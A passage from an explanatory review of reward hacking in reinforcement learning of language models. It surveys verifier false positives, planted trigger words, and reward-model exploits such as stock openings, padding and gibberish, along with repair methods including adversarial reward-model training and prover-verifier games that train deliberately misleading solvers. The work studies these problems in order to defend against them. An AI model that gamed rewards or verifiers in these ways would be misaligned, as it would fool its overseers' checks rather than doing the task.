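Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, can strongly reinforce such a cue. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. In the simplest version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a policy writes sixteen wrong solutions to Tim's cable problem and the verifier accepts only one, which ends with an invented note of approval from a maths teacher. That solution has an advantage of 0.94 and each of the others −0.06. A fixed test would count one error in sixteen, but the policy can learn only to write the note from this group. If eight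 of the other solutions had been correct and accepted, the advantage of the solution with the note would have been only 0.44. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

### Which errors can a policy exploit?

*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, both at random. Wrong answers then earn ρ⁺ on average and correct ones 1 − ρ⁻, so the difference is

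J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, J is 0.7. The policy still learns in the right direction, though usually more slowly, and nothing it writes can trigger the errors. In one reviewed experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when they flipped none. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

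A false positive is exploitable if it depends on something the policy writes often enough for training to reinforce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted every wrong answer that contained "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The "python" trigger did much less damage when the verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that contained it. When it accepted 80% of them, training slowed down but no longer collapsed completely. When it accepted 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally.

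A repair may therefore not need to remove a cue completely, as long as honest attempts get more reward. But wrong answers passed at random in that experiment, while a repaired model's remaining errors usually depend on something in the answer. If the model still accepts the teacher's note whenever the note includes a name, the note may work half the time at first and every time once the policy learns to add a name.

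Few studies have tested repairs against exploitable errors during policy training. *Checking the Checkers* counts seven, each limited to one task or a few models. The table summarizes its findings for five kinds of repair.

| Repair | Tested against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random and format-dependent errors | No test against an exploitable false positive |
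| A stronger verifier | Correct answers wrongly rejected, and some reward hacking | Studies rarely report the new verifier's own false positives |
| Training a judge on known exploits | Empty answers and discovered strings | One policy and judge in training; no policy training with Master-RM |
| A check for one specific shortcut | That shortcut | Leaves other errors in place |
| A trusted check on some training steps | Stalled and collapsed training | The policy keeps producing the trigger |

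Better accuracy on a fixed test can come with worse results in training. Huang and colleagues trained policies against their fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier, which was more accurate on hard cases than the original but easier to fool. At each checkpoint, they compared its rewards with GPT-4o's judgements of answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgements, and training eventually collapsed. Training with the original verifier showed no such instability.

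### Retraining on discovered exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of retraining in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and a separate benchmark, MindEval, rated the policy's conversations from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

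While training another policy, a language model had compiled a list of 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers used the list to build hard negatives:

1. From the answers the policy had written to a prompt, they chose one that showed none of the listed behaviours and had a reward-model score above the 75th percentile.
2. They paired it with an answer to the same prompt that showed at least one of the behaviours, and labelled that answer as rejected.
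3. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples and trained a new reward model.

The repaired reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found with the new model as mostly different from the old ones. But at least five of the 15 exploits listed for the new model closely match old ones, including stacked questions, restating what the patient said and explaining the reasons for a technique. The retraining may therefore have partly failed at level 1, on cues it had targeted. The lists don't show how common each behaviour was, so the new model may still have weakened the old cues.

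One of the new exploits is excessive brevity, with replies as short as "Night." About two-thirds of the original 20 descriptions mention padding or added length, so the new reward model may have learned to favour short replies, which would be another case of a repair turning a bonus into a penalty.

The choice of preferred answers may also have weakened the repair. The old reward model had scored them highly, so any unlisted cue that raised its scores was probably common among them. Training on them could preserve or even strengthen that cue's effect. Choosing high-scoring preferred answers also made the rejected answers less likely to be hard negatives. If the rejected answers had scored like a random sample, only about one in eight would have outscored the preferred answer in its pair. The actual share was probably higher, because the old model tended to give the listed behaviours higher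 scores. This experiment is strong evidence that one large round of retraining can fail, but weaker evidence that better-chosen pairs would fail too.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and correcting its score while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that training is reinforcing and describes them as penalties. A second pass discards penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the active list, and the reward becomes

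r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply)

Each penalized behaviour subtracts half a point from a reply's reward, so a behaviour still raises the total reward if the reward model adds more than half a point for it. The method drops a penalty once no reply in a step triggers it.

The researchers also tested the method on short stories, using another reward model and a benchmark scored out of 100. The final column gives the benchmark score after 200 steps.

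| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved both the peak and final scores, although scores still fell slightly after peaking. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but on the counselling conversations the gains were similar or larger with two other judges. The method also beat plain training with the retrained reward model.

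Penalizing one behaviour shows little sign of discouraging others. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as in ordinary training until a penalty explicitly covered them. The system was still adding penalties at step 187. It succeeds by finding new exploits quickly, but it can do so only after the policy has started using them.

### Searching for exploits before training the policy

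Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success with retraining. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other model, the adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂, provided R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt

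Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. Both scores are on a standardized scale, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer with scores of 2 and −1 gets a reward of 12, while an answer that both models score at 2 gets −18. The adversary therefore learns to avoid answers that both models score highly, so it will miss any shortcut they share.

The adversary found different weaknesses in each of three leading reward models. One rewarded answers that merely repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third gave high scores to text without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, human judges agreed that the adversarial answer was worse.

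To repair a reward model, the researchers paired the adversarial answers, labeled as rejected, with ordinary answers. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They tested the repair with the same search method that had produced the adversarial answers, so exploits that the method can't find may remain.

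Training an ordinary policy gives more independent evidence. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the repaired reward model as with a conventional one. Training was also more stable than with RRM, which adds answers to unrelated prompts. In a separate test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, the policy's best result was only slightly better, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, which the researchers attribute to the answers being too similar to one another.

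Bukharin and colleagues also used the old reward model to choose preferred answers, but they required only an above-average score and took the answers from a policy that hadn't yet trained against that model. The old model scored every rejected answer above the preferred answer it was paired with, so all the negatives were hard. This may help explain why about 1,000 pairs per round achieved more than Baldo and colleagues' 15,000, although the tasks and models also differed.

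Retraining has also worked for a verifier. When Li and colleagues trained a judge on the strings found by AdvJudge-Zero, collapsed runs on maths problems fell from 5 of 10 to 0 of 10 with a small policy (0.5 billion parameters).

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained search and reward models on small spelling and word changes, word swaps chosen to raise the score, inserted sentences, and direct changes to the model's internal word vectors. For the text changes, the loss mostly penalized the model for scoring an altered version above the original. Training on one kind often failed to protect against the others. Combining them gave stronger protection, in some cases even better than a single method gave against the attack it targeted.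 Policies trained against reward models that had received the combined training also showed less reward hacking.

### Training against a misleading solver

In maths, developers can go further and train a solver to write convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school maths problems. Each round had two stages:

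1. They trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original solver and the solvers of all previous rounds.
2. They trained a solver against that verifier. One prompt told it to be helpful and another to be misleading. The helpful role earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the misleading role for convincing incorrect ones.

For Tim's problem, the helpful role would aim for a clear $34 solution, and the misleading role would aim for a $42 solution with a hard-to-notice error. A program compared each final answer with the known answer, so the hard negatives had reliable labels.

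To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Over five rounds, the attackers generally needed more training to find an exploit. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier trained with about a hundredth of the solver's computing power. A verifier trained with a tenth as much computing power as that one remained exploitable for several more rounds. The misleading solutions also became subtler. GPT-4 judged more of their individual parts to be valid, so crude cues had probably stopped working.

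The results depended on how the solver was rewarded. With one version of the reward, the misleading solver didn't consistently need more steps in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell their solutions apart without checking the maths. The caption models that learned to detect edits had a similar problem.

In another version, closer to ordinary policy training, the solver had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The researchers trained it until less than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally withstood this training for longer, but only sometimes became harder to exploit with the other two attacker rewards, so resistance to one search method doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

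The game can also make the helpful solver less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) repeated a version of the game with small open models. The solver reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 57.0% when trained only for correct answers. They then kept the accurate solver fixed and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier could check them. This system scored 56.9%. Its misleading counterpart needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but two rounds are too few to show a lasting trend.

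*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the idea to search agents. Its misleading agent looks for cases where a correct answer is likely to be rejected because the evidence is messy. These cases are something like hard positives, which most adversarial training for reward models lacks.

### More rounds of finding and repairing

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected new preferences between the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it. A larger reward model replaced human judges. The gap between reward and judged quality tended to shrink, but most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Keeping the data from every round worked much better than using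 only the newest data, probably because the reward model would otherwise stop penalizing earlier exploits. The policies and reward models were very small, with at most 410 million parameters.

Repairing written grading rules gives similar results. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked rubrics, a language model rewrote them, and the adversary attacked again. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Across a larger set of tasks, repeated rewrites cut the exploit's average lead over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer scored higher on 33% of those tasks after repair, up from 0.1%. Most of the rubrics were still exploitable, but policies trained with the extra repair rounds reached 53.3% overall accuracy, up from 50.6%.

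A patch may also target the wrong part of an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated institutions that patched loopholes over 100 rounds of training. The policy's best scores levelled off early, but it kept finding new loopholes. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without changing why it earned a high reward, so later versions followed the wording of the ban but used the same mechanism. A reward model trained to reject only "Let's solve this problem step by step" could fail in the same way.

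### Why the results differ

The table compares the main retraining experiments.

| Study | Task | Source of new training examples | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues | Counselling | Behaviours found during one policy's training | 1 | Reward hacking returned |
| Bukharin and colleagues | General assistance | An adversary that exploits disagreement between reward models | 2 | Two to three times as many steps of improvement |
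| Kirchner and colleagues | School maths | Solvers from every round | 5 | Exploits generally took longer to find |
| Wolf and colleagues | General instructions | New preferences on the latest policy's answers | 4 | Less overoptimization, but some remained |

The task affects both the labels and the quality signal. A maths solution with the wrong final answer is a clear negative, but a counselling reply isn't necessarily worse because it starts with "Okay". The problem is that most replies start that way, which a reward model can't detect from a single reply. The counselling reward model also misranked more than a fifth of its test pairs, and when the quality signal is that weak, any remaining cues can more easily determine the ranking. Repairs can be much simpler when a program can enforce the rule. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that reward collapsed repeatedly on one set of tasks, partly because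 a lenient judge tolerated invalid tool use. After the developers added stricter execution checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed tool calls no reward, training stayed stable for another 100 steps.

More varied negatives seem to help, but the number of named behaviours is a poor measure of variety. Baldo and colleagues listed 20 behaviours, but most were forms of padding. Tamber and colleagues combined attacks that change a text in quite different ways, and Wolf and colleagues pooled answers from successive policies. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more examples of the same kind could do harm.

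A stronger policy can find exploits that a weaker one never produces. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A policy's habits also matter. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a verifier rewarded "Certainly" but also rejected some correct answers because of their language. Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", while OLMo kept using it and collapsed. The success with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy is therefore weak evidence of what a much stronger policy would find.

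Longer training also gives a policy more chances to find an exploit. Tamber and colleagues found that models could look more robust than they were when the attacker had a small search budget. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch against repaired reward functions in simulated control tasks. These policies performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. Two to three times as many stable steps is a useful gain, but it may only mean that the policy takes longer to find the next exploit.
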